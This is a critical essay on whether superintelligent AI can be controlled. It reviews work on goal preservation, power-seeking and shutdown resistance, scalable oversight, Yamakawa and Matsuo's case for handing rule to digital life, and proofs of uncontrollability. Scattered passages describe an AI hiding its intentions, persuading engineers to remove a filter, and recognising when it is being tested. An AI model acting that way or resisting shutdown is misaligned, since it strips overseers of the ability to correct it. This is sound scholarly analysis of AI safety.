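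Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *V*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Suppose an AI makes ten paper clips a day for a hundred days, but after the first day it could change its goal and make ten cakes a day instead. If it judges both plans by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores 10, because cakes don't count toward that goal. If it judges each day's output by the goal it has that day, both plans score 1,000, and it would score even higher by adopting a goal that is trivially easy to achieve.

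Only an AI that judges the future by its present goals will protect those goals. Rationality alone may not require an AI to judge this way, but AIs might well do so anyway. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed that a superintelligence could preserve its goals for other reasons, and described the paper's target as narrow. AIs that don't protect their goals would be easier to correct, because they would have less reason to resist changes to them. Friendly ones may drift, but they have no particular reason to drift towards self-preservation. Doubts about goal preservation therefore weaken the case that control is impossible at least as much as they help it.

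### How much power an AI would seek

Other critics accept that power and survival are useful but doubt that AIs would pursue them to the point of disaster. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival. An AI's goals could include respect for what people want, and without knowing how much weight each goal has, nobody can infer that it would resist being switched off.

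Not every mistake in an AI's goals is dangerous. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, to use Thorstad's example, is misaligned but not something to fear. A catastrophe would require an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs any harm to people. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will fail so badly. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could recognise what people would object to. An AI may recognise an objection and still act against it when it has the means and a strong incentive.

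The best-known mathematical support for convergence is a set of theorems published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states and asked which actions would be optimal if the rewards were shuffled among those states. Under certain conditions, an action that leaves more options open is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as an action that leaves fewer. In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among five others. If each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is best five times in six.

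Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland offers twenty outcomes, the same counting makes entering it best 20 times out of 25, so most agents would choose to go there. Either they would, which gives people an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI, or a clever agent would see that the twenty outcomes are much the same, which means that counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour. People also train an AI for particular purposes rather than picking its goals at random, so its goals may be far from typical of all possible goals.

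In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly picked goals would only be biased towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve its present desires. These biases make such choices somewhat more likely, but the argument from survival requires much more than that. The bias towards keeping present desires also counts against drift. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two leading accounts of what it means to promote a goal and concludes that they don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

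These objections have less force against a superintelligence than against ordinary AI agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. Controlling a country's gas plants, for example, would let an AI do things that controlling its transmission lines wouldn't, and vice versa. Ranking is easier when one option is control of nearly everything, because that includes whatever the AI might want. Convergence is therefore most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a superintelligence might be one. Thorstad's bank example still applies, however. Near-absolute power would be useful to an AI that respected people, but the AI might not take it, for the same reason that he leaves the bank alone. Tarsney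 finds it unclear whether aligning such agents will be hard.

### Power from curiosity

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), from the Japanese group, argue that an AI could seek power out of curiosity, and not only because power brings reward. They work with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real machine could match. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weights each by the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

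Hayashi and Takahashi connect these agents to *empowerment*, a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. Technically it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting states. If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four different results, its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same result, it is zero. In outline, their central equation is

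*E* = *I* − *D*

where *I* is empowerment, *E* is an approximation to it that an agent can work with, and *D* measures how far the agent's learned behaviour is from optimal behaviour. As the agent learns, *D* shrinks towards zero and *E* rises. From this they conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment.

The equation seems to support less than that. When *D* disappears, the approximation *E* rises to equal *I*, but this step doesn't increase *I*, which would have to grow if the agent were gathering power. The informal case is more persuasive. If two regions offer the same immediate reward but the agent can do more in one of them, an agent that values empowerment will choose that region because it may discover something useful there. This is a reason to explore and keep options open, but it takes a further argument to show that the agent would take control away from people.

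Hayashi and Takahashi warn that the problem extends to AIs with apparently benign aims, such as an AI scientist that pursues the truth out of pure curiosity. If they are right, a friendly goal isn't enough, and the AI must also accept limits on how it pursues that goal. They assume unlimited computing power and memory and report no experiments. Because they study the pursuit of power rather than changes of goal, their results at most strengthen the claim that an AI will seek survival and resources. The results don't help to show that a friendly AI would stop being friendly.

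### Three limits of the Control Paradigm

In their December 2025 framework, Yamakawa and colleagues argued from the difficulties of the supervisors instead of the motives of the AI:

1. Human supervision can't keep pace with the growing abilities of AI.
2. Values that people fix in advance go out of date.
3. The collective behaviour that emerges when many advanced AIs interact is fundamentally difficult to control.
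4. The Control Paradigm therefore becomes infeasible in the era of superintelligence.

They gave each limit only a sentence or two, so the strength of the argument depends on how one fills in the details.

The limits of supervision apply most clearly to methods in which people judge an AI's answers, such as training on human ratings. Raters who can't tell a good proof from a bad one can't reliably reward the good one. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. No existing computer can find the two prime factors of a sufficiently large number, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Nobody can check a thirty-year economic plan that way, so supervision will become inadequate for some kinds of work long before others.

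People can also use AI to supervise AI, an approach called scalable oversight. If AI's ability doubles every year and overseers always use a trusted system from the year before, the AI they oversee will still be only twice as able as their tools in twenty years, even if human ability hasn't changed. But each trusted system depends on all those before it. If each generation has a 99% chance of vetting its successor correctly, the chance that fifty vettings in a row all succeed is only about 60%. Experiments are needed to find out how well such oversight works in practice, and mathematics to determine whether some general obstacle rules it out. The argument from scale alone is evidence against supervision by unaided humans, which is a present method, but not against all control.

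Some kinds of control require little understanding. For example, engineers can cut the power to an AI whose plans they can't follow. But they would have to know when to do it and act before the AI could stop them, so a superintelligence that hid its intentions could defeat them even if the power switch worked.

An AI built in 1900 with the accepted values of its day would, in most countries, have helped keep women from voting. This is an argument against aligning an AI to fixed values, but not against control, because people who can correct an AI can update its values when their own change. The risk of outdated values is therefore a reason to want control, and it is most worrying for an AI that nobody can overrule. Makers could also tell the AI to follow whatever people want at the time, but it would then have to distinguish a real change in people's values from one it had caused.

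This limit fits badly with the fear that an AI will drift towards survival, because an AI stuck with the values of 1900 hasn't drifted. Different AIs could fail in different ways, but either failure would last only if people couldn't correct the AI, and that inability is what the arguments were supposed to establish.

**Collective behaviour.** This is the broadest limit, because it could hold even if people controlled every AI individually. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and how each pair interacts may depend on all the other agents. On 6 May 2010, as automated trading programs reacted to one another, American share indices that were already falling dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Inspecting the programs one at a time would probably not have revealed the danger.

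Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too fast. The pauses work without anyone understanding every program, because regulators have authority over the exchanges where the programs trade. People might control an AI society in a similar way while they own its data centres, networks and power supply. However, superintelligent agents might try to get round the rules on their own, whereas trading programs do so only if their owners tell them to. The pauses also deal with a kind of failure that regulators had already seen.

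Of the three limits, only the one on collective behaviour could count against all control, and only if the AI society could no longer be switched off. That may be far off if Yamakawa is right, in the branching scenarios, that AI will probably need human cooperation for decades or more. People could lose control much sooner by coming to depend on the AIs. A country whose hospitals, banks and food supply all ran on the network might be afraid to switch it off even if it still could.

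## The argument that human rule is itself unsafe

Losing control of AI would matter less if humans were going to use that control badly, and Yamakawa and Matsuo argued in 2023 that they might. Their life revolution paper proposed that humanity give up its position as "technological ruler", the life form whose technology gives it the most influence over the others. A society of digital life, made up of AI agents that run on computers and can reproduce, would take over that position. Yamakawa and Matsuo think that if humans stay in charge, they risk destroying themselves and the rest of the biosphere with their own technology, even if no AI ever disobeys them.

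### A diagram from the study of failures

Yamakawa and Matsuo set out their case in a thinking process development diagram, a tool from failure studies that a group of Japanese engineers used in 2002 to support mechanical design. The user splits a general problem into more specific ones until each is concrete enough to solve, then combines the solutions into an overall answer. Yamakawa and Matsuo number their problems K-1 to K-17 and pair each with a solution, S-1 to S-17. K-1 is the danger that technological rulers destroy one another. The seven most concrete problems are problems of biological life, and Yamakawa and Matsuo expect digitisation to solve all of them.

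| Pair | Problem for biological life (K) | Solution for digital life (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hardware, including brains, can only copy itself | Factories can build hardware to any design |
| 12 | Evolution tests new designs on living individuals, so it stays close to existing ones | Simulations can test very different designs |
| 13 | Only members of the same species share design data (genes) | The whole society shares design data |
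| 14 | Unreliable communication breeds suspicion | Digital communication is fast and reliable |
| 15 | Brains have little computing power | Computing power is plentiful |
| 16 | Intelligent individuals keep running in order to survive | Individuals can lie dormant and restart |
| 17 | Preserving genes takes many living copies | Storing data is cheap |

One chain through the diagram explains why humans can't remain intelligent enough to rule:

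1. Biological life can make new brains only by copying itself (K-11).
2. Children's brains therefore resemble their parents', and the hardware of human intelligence improves very slowly (K-6).
3. Technology keeps accelerating, so humans stop being intelligent enough to govern it (K-2).
4. Rulers who can't govern powerful technology may destroy each other with it (K-1).

The solutions follow the same steps. Digital life can build hardware to any design (S-11), so its offspring needn't resemble their parents (S-6). Each generation can design a more intelligent successor (S-2), and rulers who grow steadily wiser can govern their technology and keep their society stable (S-1).

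Human abilities can grow even though brains change slowly. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but writing, schools and computers let them do far more. Yamakawa partly answered this objection in 2024. He wrote that the brain can use tools to make up for the limits of the rest of the body, but that it can't easily modify itself and nothing can replace it. Computers already do much of the brain's arithmetic, though, so the argument depends a lot on how much of the work of government people can delegate while still making the decisions.

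The step from K-2 to K-1 is weaker. Nuclear weapons are dangerous largely because states distrust each other, and more intelligent governments might distrust each other just as much. Greater intelligence would also speed up technology. Yamakawa and Matsuo expect a digital society's technology to advance rapidly "until some breaking point", but they don't explain why its rulers would be better than humans at keeping their wisdom ahead of their power.

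### From copying to conflict

Distrust also appears in another branch of the diagram, which starts from how biological life multiplies (K-3). Bacteria, rabbits and humans produce offspring much like themselves, which reproduce in turn for as long as resources last. Exponential growth soon exceeds any finite supply. If a population doubles every generation, a supply a thousand times larger lasts only about ten generations longer.

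Individuals then compete for the available resources. Each looks after itself (K-9), because working out what would be best for everyone takes more computing power than a brain has (K-15), and because nobody can be sure what the others intend (K-14). A group that restrained itself would lose out to greedier rivals, so restraint doesn't spread. They end up fighting (K-4), which did limited damage while populations were only loosely connected. Yamakawa and Matsuo think selfish competition used to serve the survival of life as a whole fairly well. With modern technology, the same behaviour could end in a nuclear winter or a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

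They add that a growing number of individuals can do harm on this scale. This is the most convincing part of the argument. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be about 63%. But the danger has little to do with exponential reproduction, and would remain if the population were shrinking. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, where resources are most plentiful.

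Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that digital life would avoid the fighting through a "distributed goal management system", in which all the agents share a common goal. Each agent works out sub-goals that serve that goal, tells the others what they are, helps settle conflicts and monitors what the others are pursuing. If the common goal were to keep a country's power on, one agent might forecast demand while another scheduled repairs, and they would have to agree on when to shut down a line. An agent convinced that all the others have acceptable goals has no reason to attack first. Reliable communication (S-14), ample computing power (S-15) and dormancy (S-16) let the society take account of everyone's interests together (S-9), which reduces the occasions for fighting (S-4).

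### Uncontrollable AI and unsafe humans

The claim that humans cannot control superintelligence is separate from the claim that the world would be unsafe if they did. An obedient superintelligence could help its owners fight a nuclear war, and humans who would have ruled wisely could still lose control. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other, although Yamakawa and Matsuo argue for both on the grounds that humans will not remain the most intelligent beings on Earth.

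If human rule is unsafe, humanity loses less by giving up on control. In the earlier hypothetical example, putting all effort into coexistence gave a 30% chance of a tolerable future. If humans in control had less than a 30% chance of bringing about such a future, giving up on control would be better even if control were certain to work. This argument for voluntary retirement requires a very low opinion of human government or a fairly high opinion of AI.

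Coexistence doesn't depend on the premise that human rule is unsafe. Yamakawa left it out of the three prerequisites of PSS, and someone who thinks humans govern the world well can still prepare for a time when they no longer govern it. The premise is needed only to argue that people should give up control they could have kept. Even in 2023, Yamakawa and Matsuo said only that the life revolution might be the "next best option", to consider if humanity was likely to exhaust its resources, fail to stop fighting or lose its dominance to AI.

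The premise also doesn't remove the need for alignment. People would want the digital society to treat them well, so they would have to give it suitable values before handing over power. Yamakawa and Matsuo concede that there is "no guarantee" that such values would last. In the 2024 version, Yamakawa claimed only that a "properly designed" digital society could support humanity. He also wrote that humans could not manage one, so the design would have to be right from the start.

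### AI as a keeper of the peace

The idea that AI could protect people from each other is older than the life revolution. In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, Yamakawa (2019) started from the danger that a few people's destructive acts pose to everyone, and suggested that an advanced AI system could keep the peace. The system would have to run continuously and stably, be able to intervene based on a common value, and start from a minimum value that all of human society could agree on. The last condition is demanding, and a society that met it might have less need for a peacekeeper.

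Yamakawa returned to the idea after the life revolution paper. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he told the Tokyo audience in July 2025 that friendly AIs could take on "the management of catastrophic technologies", and that humanity would be more likely to survive with them than alone. The report mentions nuclear weapons as an example, and the engineered pandemics of the 2023 paper would presumably count too. A week later, *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* records, he discussed the risk that humanity destroys itself with its own tools alongside the risk that AI escapes its control. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* adds that human conflict should be restrained because it could also harm advanced AIs.

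A friendly AI might well manage dangerous technologies better than people do. It could watch constantly for suspicious orders of genetic material, and it would have no electoral motive to start a war. But this comparison assumes that the AI is friendly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with humans alone, 5% with a friendly AI in charge and 50% with an unfriendly one. Giving an AI control of weapons then reduces the risk only if the AI is more than two-thirds likely to be friendly. If uncontrollable superintelligence is coming anyway, humans can't choose to live without it, and any chance of making it friendly is worth pursuing. Even then, they needn't give it their weapons, and could try to dismantle them before it arrives. AI that people control could also do much of the monitoring, so AI's usefulness in keeping the peace is not by itself a reason to hand over power.

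### Would digital life be more peaceful?

The diagram shows clearly how one cause leads to another, but it contains no probabilities. Suppose, for example, that human rule carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that handing over power carries a one-off risk of 25% and none afterwards. The handover then improves the chance of survival only over periods longer than about 144 years. Even someone who cares about the next million years may do better to wait. If a year's research would cut the risk of the handover from 25% to 24%, the year would be worth its 0.2% risk. Human rule could therefore be unsafe in the long run and still be the right arrangement for now.

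The layout also favours digital life. Yamakawa and Matsuo list the weaknesses of biological life and ask whether digital life shares them, but they don't draw a matching diagram of weaknesses that only digital life has. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, described one such weakness at the second Tokyo event, saying that AIs act so much faster than people that one agent's misbehaviour could spread through the others like a pandemic. Hayashi warned at the same event that AIs could use language to plant false beliefs in each other. Both dangers count against S-14, because a fast and reliable channel transmits false information as well as true information. In the PSS text, Yamakawa acknowledged that a society of superintelligences might become unstable, for example because its members were too averse to risk or resources ran short.

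Digital agents may also multiply. Copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, and nothing about computers ensures that agents will make copies only when society needs them. The abstract of Yamakawa and Matsuo's 2023 paper describes the digital society as "based on exponential self-replication", which contradicts the rest of the argument and may be a slip. In his 2024 version, Yamakawa warned that if digital life forms copied themselves exponentially, their competition for resources could devastate the world. A reader of Yamakawa's version on LessWrong worried that harsh economic competition could push digital beings to sacrifice their values for efficiency. If greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones among animals, they could do the same among programs unless something stops them.

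So the peace depends on the goal management system, and that system depends on the agents' willingness to go dormant. Yamakawa and Matsuo seem to contradict themselves here. They expect humans to lose control because advanced AI will care more and more about its own survival, yet they expect the members of a digital society to let others switch them off whenever they aren't needed. They explain that a computer, unlike an animal, can save its state and start again, but that is equally true when a human switches it off.

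The two expectations could both be right if an AI trusts other AIs, but not humans, to wake it. It might also accept dormancy because the other agents would keep pursuing the same goal. In either case, the shared goal prevents conflict, and digitisation only makes coordination easier. If people could give a whole society of AIs a lasting goal, they would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

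### The survival of information

Yamakawa and Matsuo propose the "survival of information" as the common goal. They describe life as a dynamically stable state, which uses energy to repair and copy its own structure in a universe that tends towards disorder. This requires passing on information, as organisms do with DNA. They admit that this isn't enough to deduce life's universal goal, but adopt information survival because they see no promising rival. They also argue that rulers need a shared ultimate goal, because otherwise each will pursue its own interests and the powerful will take from the weak.

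The need for a common goal doesn't show that life already has one. The persistence of information doesn't make it a goal either, since evolution could preserve genes without aiming to, just as rivers carry sediment to the sea. Most people want things such as health, company and grandchildren, and describing all of these as ways of preserving information would leave out most of why they matter.

A shared goal of this kind might not prevent fighting either, because agents can disagree about *whose* information should survive. Francis I of France and his rival Charles V both wanted Milan, and they fought wars over it. Two groups of digital agents that share one data centre could likewise both want information to survive, yet fight over whose information it stores.

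In the 2024 version, Yamakawa instead described the common goal as "survival", which sounds closer to what people want. This leaves the same question open, because a digital society could survive even if humanity did not.

### What happens to people

Yamakawa and Matsuo imagine the handover in three stages, using scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the first, "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and AIs live together peacefully under property rights. As AI's lead grows, a "protector god" takes over, looking after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. In the last stage, "descendants", humanity leaves the world to digital successors, as parents leave it to their children. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey ranked these scenarios second, third and fifth. They preferred an egalitarian utopia in which nobody has an incentive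 to build superintelligence, but Yamakawa and Matsuo thought the race to develop AI made that unrealistic.

They listed five limitations of their proposal:

- They had not identified the technology that would let a digital society sustain itself.
- They had given only one example of a path to a stable digital society, and had not worked it out fully.
- They could not dispel people's discomfort at a final stage in which the only traces of humanity might be human-like patterns in a digital society.
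- They could not say whether digital agents able to speak for humanity would be ready at about the same time as digital life itself.
- They had not explored how those agents could remain valuable to the digital society for as long as possible.

The list leaves out the possibility of war within the digital society, although the main argument depends on that society being more peaceful than ours.

The discomfort described in the third item is a serious objection. Yamakawa and Matsuo allow that biological humans could survive if agents representing them can persuade the digital society to keep supporting them. But they would also count the plan as a success if only information about humans and other life on Earth reached the future. By that standard, a complete archive of human genomes and literature could make up for the death of everyone alive. Few people who want to save humanity would accept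 the archive as a substitute, because they generally want to save the people themselves.

The outcome would not be coexistence either, since one of the parties would be gone. When Yamakawa reworked the paper in 2024, he dropped the chapters on human retirement and wrote that he had emphasised how the findings could contribute to humanity's survival. The reader on LessWrong still regarded most talk of giving the future to AI as a kind of surrender. He would accept digital heirs only if they could feel what humans feel. He also wanted people to create them cautiously enough to be able to pause any that proved incompatible with human life, which works only while people can still control them.

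## Mathematical proofs of uncontrollability and what they cover

The AI Alignment Network's claim that imposed control fails "in principle" rests on the work of Yampolskiy, who set out to prove that nobody can fully control advanced AI. A claim that strong needs a proof, but the proofs in this field apply only to control as they define it, and their definitions are stricter than most people's.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

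In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy objected that researchers were trying to solve the control problem without first showing that it has a solution. A journal published his argument in 2022 as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a method able to control it could control anything simpler. But simpler systems may be controllable even if the hardest case isn't, and Yampolskiy agrees that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

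He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | How the AI treats the order |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Follows it almost literally |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Follows it with common sense |
| Aligned | Drives to the first rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet | Works out what the passenger intends |
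| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger could use a workout | Decides for itself what is best |

Delegated control is control in name only, since the passenger can't determine where the car goes. At best it is alignment.

Yampolskiy claims that none of the four types of control can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. He argues against explicit control by imagining that someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order requires disobeying it, and disobeying it also violates it, so no AI can follow every order.

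This is correct, but it does not rule out useful control. The order contradicts itself, so an obedient soldier could not follow it any more than a superintelligence could. A driver controls a car even though no car can turn left and right at once. The engineers in the power-grid example would lose nothing if their AI rejected contradictory orders, as long as it still reconnected the hospital when they told it to.

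Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He says these improved people would be so unlike us that the AI would be serving someone else, and people alive today would control nothing. He also says people alive today wouldn't be safe, because the AI would have to force the improved people's values on them or replace them. That doesn't follow, since different values needn't be hostile. His own comparison with babies suggests as much, since babies don't control their parents but are much safer with them than without them.

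Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He describes them as compromises that trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either". Yet people mostly want these kinds of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts his four kinds, sets explicit and delegated control aside because of their serious problems, and defines loss of control as a failure of the other two. The strictest part of Yampolskiy's proof therefore does not cover the kinds of control in dispute.

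### From unpredictability to uncontrollability

For implicit and aligned control, Yampolskiy relies mainly on the claim that people can't predict or understand a superintelligence. His proof that they can't predict it has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
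3. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
4. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The second step is doubtful. With unlimited time and paper, a clerk could work through the AI's program one instruction at a time and arrive at its decisions without understanding them. The proof needs the further condition that the person must make the prediction before the AI acts. Its conclusion is then reasonable, but it describes a limit on human speed.

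Yampolskiy also argues that for some of a superintelligence's decisions, no explanation could be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. He reasons that a human brain has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have more, so no human brain could represent those minds fully. But people can operate a system without representing it fully, as pilots do when they fly airliners whose computers have more possible states than any brain could represent.

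Yampolskiy then argues for uncontrollability using a theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it.

However, a regulator needs to model only what it regulates. A thermostat can keep a room warm by measuring only its temperature. Similarly, someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still be certain that it won't move a bishop like a knight, because its code allows only legal moves. Whether people could rule out a superintelligence's dangerous decisions in this way is a hard question that the proof of unpredictability doesn't answer.

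Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from economics, voting theory, fairness research and several other fields. He argues that solving the control problem would require solving problems already known to be unsolvable. For example, Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options, so an AI couldn't combine everyone's wishes in a perfectly satisfactory way. But countries still hold elections, and some voting systems are much better than others.

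His conclusions vary in strength. In the abstract he writes that advanced AI can't be "fully controlled". At the end he writes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, but also that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. His arguments show at most that control can't be guaranteed, not that it is logically impossible. He would reply that the difference hardly matters when human survival is at stake, because for such risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a 1% risk of extinction is much better than a 50% risk, even if 1% is still too high.

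The scope of the proofs also depends on how control is defined. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic, defines it as one system's ability to influence another to bring about a state the first one wants. This definition doesn't mention certainty or require obedience to every order, so proofs about certainty and contradictory orders don't show that control in this sense is impossible.

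### The halting-problem proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved a more rigorous result, which a journal published in 2021. They began with an assumption favourable to control, that people could state in a programming language exactly what counts as harm. They then asked whether two programs could exist:

- *Harm(R, D)* takes any program *R* and any input *D*, and always gives a correct answer to whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans.
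- *Control(R, D)* blocks *R* if it would harm humans, and otherwise lets it run.

For a superintelligence, *D* might be the state of the whole world. *Harm* can simulate *R* in isolation, but it can't rely on the simulation finishing, because *R* might run forever and *Harm* must eventually return an answer.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program called *Halts* could. Someone could then write a program called *Contrary*, which takes the code of any program and uses *Halts* to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If so, *Contrary* runs forever, and if not, it stops. When *Contrary* is given its own code, it runs forever if *Halts* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halts* predicts that it will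 run forever. *Halts* is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues connected halting to harm with a program of two lines:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let *T* be any program and *I* any input. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is a calculation with no effect on the outside world.
2. *HaltHarm* reaches its second line only if *T* stops.
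3. *HaltHarm* therefore harms humans if *T* stops on input *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. If *Harm* existed, anyone could use it on *HaltHarm* to find out whether *T* stops.
5. *Harm* would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
6. So *Harm* can't exist. Neither can *Control*, because whether it blocked *HaltHarm* would reveal the same answer.

This theorem applies to all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that its programming language would include an instruction to harm humans. It could then run *HaltHarm* for any *T*, so no checker could always judge correctly whether it would harm humans.

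But a laptop can run any program too, within the limits of its memory. The same reasoning shows that nobody can write a perfect virus checker, yet people use laptops safely most of the time. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that none will set off a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because adaptive programs are harder to predict, but they say computability theory can't settle the matter.

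### Rice's theorem in plain words

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a much more general result. If a yes-or-no question about how programs behave has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. For example, nobody can write a program that always determines whether another program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. Whether a program would harm humans is a question of this kind, and so is whether it is superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from the second that people might not know when superintelligence had arrived.

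The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written. It is easy to decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The theorem also concerns only methods that must work for *every* program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any attempt to solve the halting problem must fail in infinitely many cases but may still give correct answers in others.

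The history of "busy beavers" shows that people can settle particular cases even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify them. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that they do, which settled every case of that size and confirmed the known champion. This took decades, though, and any phone app is far more complicated than these programs.

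### What a designer can still prove

People who build an AI don't have to judge every possible program. They need to judge one, and they can choose one that is easy to judge. For example, suppose the engineers put a filter between the AI and the power grid:

```
Filter(AI, situation):
    ask the AI for an order and wait up to one minute
    if the order is on the approved list, carry it out
    otherwise, do nothing
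```

Reading these lines is enough to prove that the filter will never carry out an order that isn't on the list, whatever the AI is, even if it is *HaltHarm*. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the proof is about one program and doesn't require predicting what the AI will recommend.

The proof covers only part of what people would want. A series of approved orders might still cut off the hospital, or the AI might persuade an engineer to remove the filter. Real harm is also hard to define, whereas in the theorem it is a single labelled instruction. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's further objection that a safety proof about a mathematical computer might not apply to a physical one, because applying it would depend on laws of physics that people may have wrong.

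Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting a superintelligence so that its behavior could be verified. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, already works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that similar restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Yampolskiy likewise claims that restricted intelligence can't outperform. The main question seems to be whether a restricted AI can still be useful enough, and neither claim is a theorem. An AI that could only propose vaccines, which people then tested like any other vaccine, might help a great deal in an epidemic, although a proposal could contain a danger that the tests missed. People can prove less about an AI as they give it more freedom to act without such checks.

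The theorems don't rule out high reliability either. Computers look for large prime numbers using a test that is sometimes wrong. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the test with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion times. Cryptography relies on numbers that have passed such tests. The test is reliable because it uses random choices and the number can't change in response to them. But a superintelligence might learn to recognise when people were testing it, and passing a thousand tests would then be much weaker evidence.

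In the comments on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant expected error correction to keep corruption to "approximately 0 times until heat death" (the end of the universe). Another replied that this attributed "a magical quality" to error-correcting code. Error correction can greatly reduce corruption. If a computer stores three copies of an AI's goal, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, at least two will be corrupted only about three times in a million. But this protects a bad goal as well as a good one, and it doesn't ensure that the AI will interpret a good goal as its makers intended.

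### Critics and Yampolskiy's replies

Before Yampolskiy published his paper, Russell had pointed out that people can choose which program to build. He agreed that they would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but noted that they will design their own. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but replies that it won't happen in practice. He writes that a leading AI conference may attract 10,000 people, of whom about 100 attend its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that one of them would build the first general AI would be only about 9%. He concludes that people would face an arbitrary AI in the other 91% of cases.

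This treats the builder of the first general AI as a random conference attendee, but the builder is more likely to be one of a few rich companies. An AI also wouldn't be arbitrary just because its makers weren't safety specialists, since they would still choose its training and could discard versions that behaved badly. Most importantly, the percentages describe how researchers spent their time around 2020, and hiring more safety researchers would change them. They could therefore support the claim that control isn't achievable in time, but not the claim that it is impossible.

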